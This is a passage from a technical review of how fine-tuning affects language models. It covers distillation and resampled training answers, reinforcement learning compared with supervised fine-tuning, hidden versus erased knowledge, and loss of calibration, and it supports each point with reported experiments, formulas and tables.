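*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the merchant study, gives the clearest evidence that early stopping is not to blame. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 80,000 answers that GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, gave to programming problems. After up to nine passes through this data, Qwen3-8B's accuracy had fallen from 18.8 to 8.7 percent on OJBench, a set of programming contest problems, and from 55.1 to 41.3 percent on one version of LiveCodeBench. Some of the decline may come from the tests' limit of 40,000 tokens. GPT-OSS itself needed more than that to show its full ability, and a model trained on its answers could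 also run out of tokens.

Differences in the starting models may explain why these results seem to conflict with the recoveries. Ren and colleagues and Kopiczko and colleagues began with raw pretrained models, which had no practised way of reasoning to lose, whereas Qwen3-8B was already a finished reasoning model. When Huang and colleagues trained the raw version of Qwen3-8B on the same GPT-OSS answers, its OJBench score rose to about 7 percent. The stronger, finished model fell to 9 percent on the same data, so the two models converged, much as the graders and speech models did after training on the same material.

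Imitation therefore doesn't always harm a model, since many models recover and improve. Extra steps can carry a model through the dip, but the training answers and the model's ability limit the level it reaches afterwards. If the starting model is already above that level, more steps won't help. Kopiczko and colleagues saw the same limit when they varied which model wrote the solutions. With solutions by Qwen3-8B, raising the budget from 6,400 to 25,600 steps lifted the best average accuracy from 26.1 to 35.5 percent. With solutions by Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase lowered it from 21.6 to 20.8 percent.

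### Rewriting answers to suit the model

If the trouble lies in unfamiliar wording, it might help to keep the content of an expert's answer and change how it is expressed. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, give a precise version of this idea. For each problem they want training solutions x drawn from

target(x) ∝ p(x) if x is acceptable, and 0 otherwise

where p(x) is the probability that the starting model would write x after seeing only the problem. For mathematics, "acceptable" means that the solution uses the expert's information and reaches the correct answer. Among all distributions that contain only acceptable solutions, this one is closest to the model's own, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

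Sampling from the model until it happens to succeed would work, but only on problems that it can already solve. Karan and colleagues instead show the model the expert solution and ask it to write one in its own words. They then cut the result at a random point and have the model rewrite the rest, again with the expert solution in view. The new version x′ replaces the old version x with probability

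min(1, [p(x′) q(x)] / [p(x) q(x′)])

where q is the probability of a version when the model can see the expert solution. If two versions are equally likely with that help, but the new one is three times as likely without it, the new one always wins. In the reverse case it wins one time in three. Repeating this moves the text towards what the model might have written unaided.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B, a raw pretrained model, with about 8,200 of the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The table gives percent accuracy on new problems from the same source and average percent accuracy across tests of chemistry, general knowledge and science.

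| Training | Hard mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 42.2 |
| Expert solutions | 24.3 | 38.9 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 26.7 | 40.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 45.7 | 41.4 |
| Resampled expert solutions | 49.5 | 42.0 |
| Resampled solutions, then GRPO | 54.5 | 43.0 |

The original solutions made the model worse at the trained task, while the resampled ones made it much better. Karan and colleagues tried only one or two passes over the data, so longer training might have repaired some of the damage. Answer format may also account for part of the gains. The untuned model scored 24.5 percent on MATH500, lower than its score on the hard problems, even though MATH500 includes easier ones. This suggests that the scoring script missed some of its answers.

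The rewritten text also has to suit the model being trained. When Karan and colleagues trained a Qwen model on solutions resampled for Olmo, another model family, it did worse than with any other method they compared. So general tidying of the solutions can't explain the improvement.

Ordinary expert answers worked well when the model had more to learn. Training on GPT-5's original solutions to chemistry problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's chemistry score from 34.3 to 61.8 percent, while training on resampled solutions raised it to 66.0. The difference was bigger for the model's other abilities, whose average score fell from 59.7 to 52.0 with the original solutions but only to 58.6 with resampled ones.

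The method uses a lot of compute per example. The paper's formula implies that a solution of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens, requires generating more than 100,000 tokens. That is feasible for a few hundred examples, so the method may suit small datasets best.

Huang and colleagues divide the writing between two models. GPT-OSS supplies the parts that solve the problem, such as code and calculations, and Qwen3-8B supplies the connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see". The models take turns, writing up to 20 tokens at a time. Two small classifiers find where the text changes from one kind to the other and discard whatever follows. The table compares this method with others for Qwen3-8B.

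| Source of the training answers | LiveCodeBench-V5 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.1 | 18.8 |
| GPT-OSS alone | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, after seeing GPT-OSS's answer | 51.5 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, best of five attempts | 54.6 | 18.3 |
| Both models in turn | 62.9 | 25.4 |

GPT-OSS wrote about 78 percent of the tokens in the joint answers, so a small share of familiar phrasing turned a large loss into a gain. The joint answers also tended to be shorter than GPT-OSS's own, which may have helped the model finish within the limit.

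Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, offer an explanation for why so few tokens matter. They score how well each token fits the model's own distribution with

φ = log p(token) + H

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how undecided it is. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01. If the model considers 100 tokens equally likely, H is 4.6 and φ is zero, so the token is unremarkable. If the model is nearly certain of something else and H is only 0.1, φ is −4.5. For text that the model samples itself, φ averages zero. For text from elsewhere, the expected score is negative, by the KL divergence between the two sources.

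In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, the model was already likely to write most of the tokens from outside sources. Most of the mismatch came from a few tokens, typically conjunctions and other linking words. These tokens have the largest effect in ordinary fine-tuning because the model gives them a low probability. Much of a short fine-tune may therefore go toward teaching the model to write "but" where it would have written "however".

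### Limits of the model's own answers

Training a model on its own answers is safer than training it on answers from another source, but it doesn't reliably improve the model. In the programming experiment, training Qwen3-8B on the best of five of its own attempts barely changed its scores. Training it on answers it wrote after seeing GPT-OSS's solution made it worse.

Those answers are only loosely the model's own, because a model that can see the solution writes differently from one that has to find it. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as the solution. Across four models, they found drops of up to 40 percent in mathematical reasoning. They trace the losses to missing expressions of doubt. The informed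 copy does not need to write that a step may be wrong, so the model learns to proceed confidently without the information that justified the confidence. The harm was smallest on problems similar to the training ones and largest on unfamiliar problems, where it is useful to doubt a step and change course.

The self-distilled model in the mathematics table also got worse, even though it trained on prefixes it had written itself. On-policy prefixes are evidently not enough to prevent this decline if the training targets for continuing them come from a copy of the model that was given the solution. Resampling partly avoids this problem because it favours text that would also be likely without the solution.

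A model's answers can also become outdated during training. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to shorten a model's reasoning without making it less accurate. They sampled eight answers per question, kept the correct ones under 3,500 tokens, took a training step and sampled again from the updated model. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average answer shrank from 8,199 to 2,454 tokens, while accuracy over five mathematics tests fell only from 73.3 to 72.8 percent. They then sampled a large batch of answers instead, trained on it for one epoch and repeated this seven times. Accuracy fell substantially and the answers became only modestly shorter, although the model had written all the training data shortly before.

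Training on a fixed set of a model's past answers may miss the main benefit of on-policy training, so the method is harder to apply lightly. The sampling settings also matter. When Zhao and colleagues sampled at a temperature below 1, which favours the most likely tokens, the answers became too short and accuracy fell or collapsed.

Training on a mix of sources can work better than training on either one alone. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics solutions from two sources. One was Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The other was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B already improved through reinforcement learning, whose writing was closer to the starting model's. Both sources improved the model's mathematics by similar amounts. On twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning, the closer source gave better results than the stronger one,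 and a mixture of 70 percent from the closer source and 30 percent from the stronger one did best.

The exact proportion is not a general rule. When Hou and colleagues used about 138,000 solutions instead of about 15,000, the best mixture was 90 to 10. Scores on individual tests also fluctuated. On a set of Chinese exam questions, neighbouring mixtures scored 36, 48, 28 and 53 percent.

Some of the apparent differences in reasoning probably come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1 percent. Random guessing would do better, so the model most likely failed to give answers the scoring script could read. The model trained on the closer source scored 19.4 percent, but this may be more because it kept its original answer format than because it reasoned better.

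### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, and many researchers think this is why it has a reputation for doing less damage than supervised fine-tuning. Hübotter and colleagues used it for their test-time curricula, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME25 from 23.3 to 41.7 percent by training on related problems. They attribute part of the gain to reasoning rather than learning the answer format. The result isn't a controlled comparison with their test-set experiment, which used a different model and different training problems. They also reported the best score reached during training, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

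Reinforcement learning has no general advantage in more closely matched comparisons. In the mathematics experiment by Karan and colleagues, it clearly beat training on the original expert solutions but not training on the resampled ones. When Ren and colleagues ran reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on the same problems for the same number of steps, supervised fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, though the two methods used different amounts of computation. Hou and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually uses several attempts per problem, while supervised fine-tuning uses one solution. When they gave both methods the same number of attempts, including wrong ones, the two generalized about equally well.

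In Nie's small experiment with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the effect of supervised fine-tuning depended on how intense it was. Gentle fine-tuning raised accuracy on GSM8K from 44.8 to 51.2 percent and left general knowledge intact. Reinforcement learning reached 47.2 percent. A deliberately harsh supervised run, with five passes over the data and a high learning rate, lowered accuracy to 42.0 percent and also damaged general knowledge.

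Nie then used the damaged model as a teacher. A fresh copy of the starting model wrote the beginnings of solutions, the damaged model continued them, and the fresh copy learned from the continuations. The fresh copy reached 46.6 percent and beat its teacher on all three tests. The damaged model could apparently still write useful continuations from a sensible beginning, which fits the idea that part of its trouble came from building on its own text. But the gains over the starting model could be due to chance, and gentle training on ordinary reference answers still gave the best result on the trained task.

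Reinforcement learning also needs the model to succeed some of the time. GRPO, the method in most of these comparisons, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model is right with probability p, the average size of the advantage in a large group is

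2√(p(1 − p))

This is 1 when the model is right half the time and about 0.2 when it is right once in a hundred attempts. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the problem. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, proved a related result for a much simpler learner that repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options. When the best option starts out unlikely, a learner that resamples after every step keeps choosing worse options for a long time. It finds the best option much faster if it takes several steps on each batch, which makes the data somewhat off-policy. A model with no useful skill to protect can therefore gain from answers it would not have written, and it may need them to start learning a task it always fails.

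## Knowledge that is hidden and knowledge that is erased

When a fine-tuned model stops giving an answer it used to give, the answer may be gone from its weights, or it may still be there but the usual question no longer elicits it. A test score can't distinguish the two cases, since the model is wrong in both. Recovery tests try to restore the lost performance without supplying the missing answers, either by changing the prompt or by briefly retraining the model on other old examples. If the performance returns, the knowledge was hidden, and researchers call the loss spurious forgetting. If it doesn't, the knowledge may be gone, or the test may have been too weak to recover it.

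### Recovery with a different prompt

A new prompt doesn't change the weights, so any answer it recovers must already have been in the model, unless the prompt reveals it. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, found that a different prompt can restore abilities that a model seems to have lost in fine-tuning. They explain this by task inference, the step in which a model works out from the prompt which task to do. In their account, fine-tuning can disturb this step while leaving the ability intact. This fits the steel-frame model, which could rank storeys again after seeing two worked rankings.

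A failed prompt test is weak evidence that an ability has been erased. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a series of classification tasks and then tested it on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a text. Its accuracy fell from 57.9 to 47.4 percent with a plain instruction, but from 59.0 to 24.2 percent with five worked examples in the prompt, which is about what guessing would give. Anyone who tested only with worked examples would have wrongly concluded that the ability was gone.

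Translating a prompt can also hide an ability. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that versions of Llama-2 13B scored at or near chance on questions about social situations when the prompt was translated, even when they could answer the same questions in English.

### Recovery with retraining

Retraining can reverse changes that prompting can't, but it can also teach the model the answers again. To rule this out, researchers must use retraining examples that neither contain the tested answers nor help the model guess them. Suppose a model no longer gives the birth years of 100 people. A researcher can retrain it on 50 of them and test it on the other 50. The model can't infer one person's birth year from another's, so if it then gets most of the second group right, it must have stored those years all along.

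Deeb and Roger (2024) used this design in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to test methods meant to delete knowledge. They note that the speed of relearning is hard to interpret by itself, because there is no reliable baseline for how fast is suspicious. Later work sometimes relaxes the design. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains models on paragraphs about a deleted concept, leaving out direct answers to the test questions. These paragraphs might still help a model guess the answers, so recovery is weaker evidence that the knowledge was only hidden than it is after retraining on unrelated birth years.

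### Half of the old facts restored the other half

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known retraining test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented biographies with six facts per person, such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and trained a language model from scratch on 100,000 of them. They then taught it the old task, which was to answer questions about people from those biographies. The new task was to answer the same kinds of question about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its training data.

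Accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within the first 150 steps of training on the new one. Zheng and colleagues then took copies of the model saved at different points, retrained each for one epoch on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100 percent. The copy from the end of training on the new task, tens of thousands of steps later, recovered to 96 percent.

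Their formal definition follows the same procedure. Let L be a model's loss on the old task. Forgetting is spurious if

L(after new task) ≫ L(before new task)

L(after retraining) = L(before new task)

where the retraining data share no knowledge with the old test or the new task. Exact equality is an ideal, and by this standard the last copy had lost a little for good.

The drop is in accuracy on the first token of each answer, while the recovery counts an answer only if every token is right. The recovery uses the stricter measure, so the difference doesn't exaggerate it. Everyone with the same employer also works in the same city, so if the questions about employer and city were split between the two halves, the answer to one could help with the other. This possible leak affects only two of the six kinds of question.

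The experiment shows that the facts survived, but not that they could be recovered with little data. The old task had six questions about each of 50,000 people, so retraining on half of it took about 150,000 questions. Other behaviour can return after much less training. Zheng and colleagues restored a chat model's refusals with ten examples.

The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given kind of question. The first 150 steps of training on the new task changed the weights in nearly the same directions as learning the old task had, which suggests these steps were undoing that earlier learning. Freezing the lowest layers raised final accuracy on the old task from 11 to 44 percent without any old data. Mixing in 20 percent of the old data raised it to 77 percent. But both tasks asked the same kinds of question in the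 same format, so it isn't obvious why learning one should undo the other.

### How one shift can hide many facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They start from a small network that stores facts as pairs. Each fact i has a key, which stands for the question, and an answer. The key is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a direction shared by all the keys, eᵢ is a random direction belonging to that fact alone, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In a question about someone's hometown, the wording would supply the shared part and the name the individual part. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state, the network's internal representation of the question. Normalization then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, and a final layer scores every possible answer.

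The answers are split into two halves. One group of old facts, A, has answers only in the first half, and another group, B, has answers only in the second. All the new facts have answers in the second half, as B does.

Training on a new fact changes the hidden state of every question whose key resembles that fact's key. Any two keys overlap by about α, so the hidden state hₐ of each old fact moves at the rate

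dhₐ/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error of the new facts, expressed as a direction in the space of hidden states. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the old fact, so all the old hidden states move together.

The average error is large at first because the new answers are all in the second half of the vocabulary. The untrained predictions for the new facts are spread over both halves, so training on each new fact shifts probability towards the second half. If the new answers came from both halves, these shifts would mostly cancel.

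The common shift also raises the scores of second-half answers to old questions. Suppose that, for someone from Boston, the model scores Boston at 5, Denver at 3 and Miami at 1, and only Miami is in the second half. If the shift adds 6 to Miami, the model answers "Miami". Boston still scores higher than Denver, so the model still has the information that distinguishes the right city from others in its half.

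Normalization can later reverse the shift. Because the hidden state has a fixed length, a larger shared part leaves less room for the part that identifies the individual fact. Early in training this helps with the new facts, since their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned them, their individual parts point to the right answers and the shift gets in the way, so training reduces it. With some simplifying assumptions, the size s of the shift changes at the rate

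ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_shared − sγ_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions, and σ is the size of the individual part of the new facts' hidden states. γ_shared measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and γ_own measures the same for the individual parts.

The shift grows when the bracket is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Take σ = 1 and s = 2. Early on, γ_shared might be 0.5 and γ_own −1, which makes the bracket 2.5, so the shift grows. After the model has learned the new facts, γ_shared is near 0 and γ_own might be 1. The bracket is then about −2, so the shift shrinks, and the old facts become readable again although they never appear in training.

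Recovery is incomplete because each old fact also picks up small changes from new facts whose individual keys overlap with its own. These changes differ from fact to fact, and normalization doesn't reverse them. When the small network got an old fact of group A wrong, it gave the answer for the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as the answer for a random new fact.

### Testing the mechanism

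Palit and colleagues removed the three ingredients one at a time. As the keys had less in common, the collapse weakened until only gradual forgetting remained. Forgetting was also only gradual when the new answers came from both halves. Without normalization, recall of the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

At the lowest point, the small network recalled 17 percent of the facts in group A, but it still ranked the right answer first within its own half for 93 percent of them. Removing the part of the weight change that acts on the shared direction brought recall back to 100 percent. After about 1,000 steps, the same edit raised recall from 55 to 91 percent.

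They then trained an eight-layer Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on biographies of 4,000 invented people, fine-tuned it on 500 new ones, and saw the same pattern. Recall of group A fell to 12 percent, but the right answer still came first within its half for 86 percent of the facts. Subtracting the average change in the answer scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

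That Transformer lacked the feed-forward layers that ordinary language models have. A version with those layers fell only to 53 percent, recovered to 93 percent and later declined to 75 percent. The collapse may therefore be milder in more realistic networks.

The mechanism doesn't fully explain the result of Zheng and colleagues. They drew old and new answers from the same lists, and Palit and colleagues saw no collapse under that condition. Something else must therefore have hidden the old facts, or at least helped to hide them. But a change shared by all the old facts would explain why retraining on half of them restored the rest.

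### A pretrained language model

Palit and colleagues tracked 422 facts in OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on ordinary text. The facts covered subjects such as manufacturers, headquarters and citizenship. They then fine-tuned the model on one of two sets of new facts. One set gave 250 invented people random employers, cities, countries and languages, and the other matched real products with their manufacturers. In both sets, no new answer began with the same token as an old answer.

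At various points during fine-tuning, they used singular value decomposition to split the total change in each weight matrix into directions, then removed the strongest one. If the new facts push the model in a common direction, this edit should remove much of that push. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87 percent of the old facts. The table shows recall in percent during fine-tuning.

| New facts | Steps | Old facts | Old facts after the edit | New facts | New facts after the edit |
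|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

At step 80, the edit reversed about five sixths of the loss caused by training on invented people. Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The edit also removed some of the new knowledge, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models that recalled equally many new facts about products. When both recalled 34 percent of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88 percent of the old ones and the unedited model 73 percent. When both recalled 66 percent, the figures were 79 and 72 percent. The edit therefore does more than undo some of the training, but its advantage is smaller than the table alone suggests.

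Without the edit, recall of the old facts partly recovered when the new facts were about invented people, but kept falling when they were about products. The proposed reason is that the type of product hints at the type of manufacturer. The shared direction would therefore remain useful for the new facts, so training would not reverse the shift. But the two sets of facts differ in other ways, and the experiment used only one pretrained model. Palit and colleagues expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data.

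Better access can also raise a score. In the first 25 to 30 steps, recall of the old facts rose from 87 to about 93 percent. For every fact the model newly got right, it had already ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers, but had ranked a continuation that wasn't an answer higher still. Fine-tuning on documents that state facts had made it more likely to give an answer.

A developer who stopped fine-tuning after 80 steps on the invented people would have a model that recalled few of the old facts and almost none of the new ones. This resembles the temporary dip in reasoning training, although the cause may be different. Training on fewer new facts did less harm. In the Transformer with feed-forward layers, recall of the old facts stayed above 90 percent with 125 or 250 new people but fell as low as 53 percent with 500. Higher learning rates made the drop larger.

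### Damage that lasts

Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent the slow erosion. When Palit and colleagues blocked all changes along the shared direction throughout the small network's training, recall of the old facts never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45 percent, no better than the 51 percent without the block. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts during training raised the lowest point in recall of the other facts from 17 to 50 percent, but raised their final recall only from 54 to 62 percent.

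Luo and colleagues give a different account of slow loss, based on their artificial grammar. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so part of every weight change is noise. With the optimizer Adam, a consistent gradient moves a weight by an amount proportional to ηt after t steps at learning rate η, while noise moves it by an amount proportional to η√t. Moving a weight a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η for a consistent gradient and 1/η² for noise.

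Tripling the learning rate should then make a model stop using the missing grammar rules three times sooner, but lose its internal representation of them nine times sooner. Measurements at three learning rates fit both predictions. The representation also decayed on the same schedule when the researchers stopped penalizing tokens the model had already learned to avoid, so continued suppression wasn't the cause. A penalty for moving away from the starting weights delayed the decay and, when strong enough, prevented it.

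Both accounts may be right. The new facts in one experiment could overwrite old ones, while the grammar experiment only removed options and taught nothing new. Either way, a lower learning rate should help protect stored knowledge, even if training takes more steps.

Some loss of knowledge may be unavoidable when a model has to store more than it has room for. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that limited capacity sets a lower bound on forgetting. Replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, and text the model generates itself works as well as the original data.

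### From facts to skills

The clearest evidence for hidden knowledge comes from invented facts, which researchers can split into groups so that learning one group doesn't help a model infer another. A skill such as multi-step arithmetic can't be split this way, because practice on some problems helps with others. A model that recovers the skill after retraining may therefore have relearned it. The recovery of reasoning scores during longer training is also ambiguous, because the model was still practising mathematics.

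One way to tell whether knowledge is hidden or erased is to compare relearning with learning from scratch. Luo and colleagues did this with their grammar, whose rules resemble skills more than isolated facts do. They took copies of the tuned model that still represented the missing rules but no longer used them, and retrained these copies on the full grammar. The copies relearned the rules at the upper three of the four levels much faster than an untrained network learned them. Copies saved after the representations had decayed kept this advantage only at the highest level.

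The lowest level was an exception throughout. An untrained network learned that level's rules within very few steps, while the tuned model took longer because it first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a skill is gone. These comparisons come from a single random seed, but the bilingual model behaved similarly. Early in tuning on English alone, it could recover French immediately, but recovery became much harder once its representation of French had started to deteriorate. That deterioration began after about 100 steps, so the period of easy recovery can be short.

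For larger models, the evidence is more indirect. Jiang and colleagues examined function vectors, which summarize the activity of the parts of a model that matter most for doing a task from worked examples. They conclude that models forget mainly because they activate the wrong function for an input, and much less because training overwrites the function itself. In one series of tasks, Llama-2-7B-chat's score for counting objects fell to 67 percent of its starting value after the second task, then rose to 122 percent two tasks later. The skill evidently could be recovered, but the intervening tasks may have taught the model something useful for counting.

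Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe an even sharper change in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a study of models tuned to reason in Greek. In a logic test, the model had to label statements as true, false or unknown. Changing only the random seed used in training lowered its accuracy on true statements from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, while its accuracy on false and unknown statements barely changed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the drop to a stronger tendency to answer "unknown", and the stable results on the other statements support this explanation.

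## Loss of calibration

Fine-tuning can make a model more accurate but harder to rely on, because its confidence no longer indicates which answers need checking.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence in an answer is a number between 0 and 1. On a multiple-choice question, it is usually the probability the model gives to the option it chooses. For a longer answer, researchers often average the probabilities of the tokens. A model has perfect calibration if, for every confidence level q,

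P(answer is right | confidence = q) = q

so that 70 percent of the answers with confidence 0.7 are right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model is from this ideal. It sorts N answers into bins by confidence, typically ten bins of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, accuracyₘ is the share of them that are right, and confidenceₘ is their mean confidence.

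Discrimination is how well a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if it separates the two groups completely.

A model can have either property without the other. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to check. If it instead gave 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1 and its ECE 0.28. A user who knew to set the threshold at 0.97 could find every mistake, but one who read the confidences as probabilities would trust the model far too much.

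### A review rule that stops working

Suppose a company releases a model's answers automatically when the model's confidence is at least 0.9 and sends the rest to a human. Before tuning, the mean confidence on 100 answers is 0.72 and 70 are right, so mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.02. After tuning, the mean confidence is 0.95 and 75 are right, so the gap is 0.20. The table shows one way the individual answers could produce these averages.

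| | Mean confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, released | 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Before tuning, sent to a human | 0.66 | 80 | 51 | 29 |
| After tuning, released | 0.96 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| After tuning, sent to a human | 0.86 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The tuned model makes 25 mistakes instead of 30, but 20 of its mistakes go out unchecked, compared with 1 before tuning. As with the model that spoke too often in group conversations, raising the confidence threshold can correct much of this problem, but only if wrong answers still tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

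### Why confidence keeps rising

Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for becoming more confident even when it already chooses the right answer. For example, raising the probability of the correct option from 0.6 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.51 to 0.01 without changing the model's answer.

*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the mT5 study) found that this problem is worst on material the model already knows. To identify such material, it used a method from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which puts each question to the starting model with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, the method records the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. A question is "highly known" if the most likely answer is right for all ten sets, and "unknown"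 if none of the 170 answers is right. Wang and colleagues left out the questions between these two extremes.

Llama 3 8B, already trained as an assistant, was fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When the model already knew the answers to the training questions, its accuracy on new questions levelled off after about 200 steps, while its confidence kept rising. When it didn't know the answers, accuracy and confidence rose together. At step 600, AUROC was 0.77 after training on known questions and 0.85 after training on unknown ones, so known questions hurt discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) as well as calibration.

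The researchers then made six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown questions to all known ones in steps of one fifth. ECE rose with the share of known questions on OpenBookQA and two other question sets. Even replacing one fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made calibration worse. The trend also appeared in three other model families or sizes, with full fine-tuning, and on medical questions without answer options. Accuracy followed no regular pattern.

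Using such extreme questions may explain part of the result. The model's preferred option is right on every known question, so it can reduce its loss by becoming more confident in whatever it already prefers, but on new questions that preference is sometimes wrong. The "unknown" questions probably have the opposite effect. A model that was unsure among four options would usually pick the right one at least once in 170 attempts, so these are mostly questions where it firmly prefers a wrong option, and training on them penalizes that confidence.

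The pattern is less reliable in ordinary datasets, where many questions fall between these extremes. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the known questions from ordinary training sets, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but got worse on OpenBookQA.

### Limiting confidence during training

Because deleting known examples didn't work reliably, Wang and colleagues kept them and changed the loss:

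loss = −log p(right answer) + α × K × C

K is 1 for an example the model already knows and 0 otherwise, C penalizes high confidence, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The training program treats an example as known if its current loss is below a threshold, which the program updates as the model learns. One version of C uses label smoothing, which trains the model to give the right answer a probability somewhat below 1 and to spread the rest over the alternatives.

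The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on new questions from the same source as the training data. Accuracy is in percent, and ECE is in percentage points.

| Training data | Accuracy, ordinary tuning | Accuracy with the penalty | ECE, ordinary tuning | ECE with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8 | 85.6 | 11.2 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4 | 81.6 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| WinoGrande, small | 78.0 | 80.1 | 20.5 | 8.9 |
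| WinoGrande, medium | 84.5 | 84.5 | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| BoolQ | 90.1 | 90.2 | 9.5 | 2.0 |

The penalty greatly improved calibration without lowering accuracy. Applying it to every example, whether or not the model already knew the answer, did lower accuracy, apparently because it hindered learning on the questions the model didn't yet know. Calibration improved less on unfamiliar subjects. After tuning on OpenBookQA, ECE on psychology questions was 23.4 with ordinary training and 14.8 with the penalty.

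The tables compare tuned models only with each other, not with the starting model, so they can't show how much fine-tuning worsened calibration or whether the penalty fully prevented that.

### New facts and false answers

Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown examples can make a model give more false answers, even if they improve calibration. They tuned PaLM 2-S, a raw pretrained model from Google, on factual questions such as where a town is located. They varied the share of unknown facts and kept the dataset size fixed.

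The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped after 5 to 10 epochs, when the score on separate development questions was highest, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 epochs, the model had memorized all of them and got worse at recalling other facts. The table shows percent accuracy on new questions.

| Training facts | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known facts, early stop | Highly known facts, 50 epochs |
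|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

A simple equation fitted the results across the different mixtures well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and u is the same fraction for unknown examples. Learning an unknown example lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it.

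Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". In a dataset where half the facts were unknown, this raised accuracy from 43.0 to 61.8 percent on the questions the model answered, and prevented the later decline. But the model answered only 58.7 percent of the questions, so it got about 36 percent of all questions right, down from 43. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

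The findings about calibration and false answers are compatible because they concern different things. If a model's accuracy falls from 70 to 60 percent and its mean confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.60, it has lost knowledge without becoming overconfident. Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, and most of the harm they found came from training far beyond the best stopping point.

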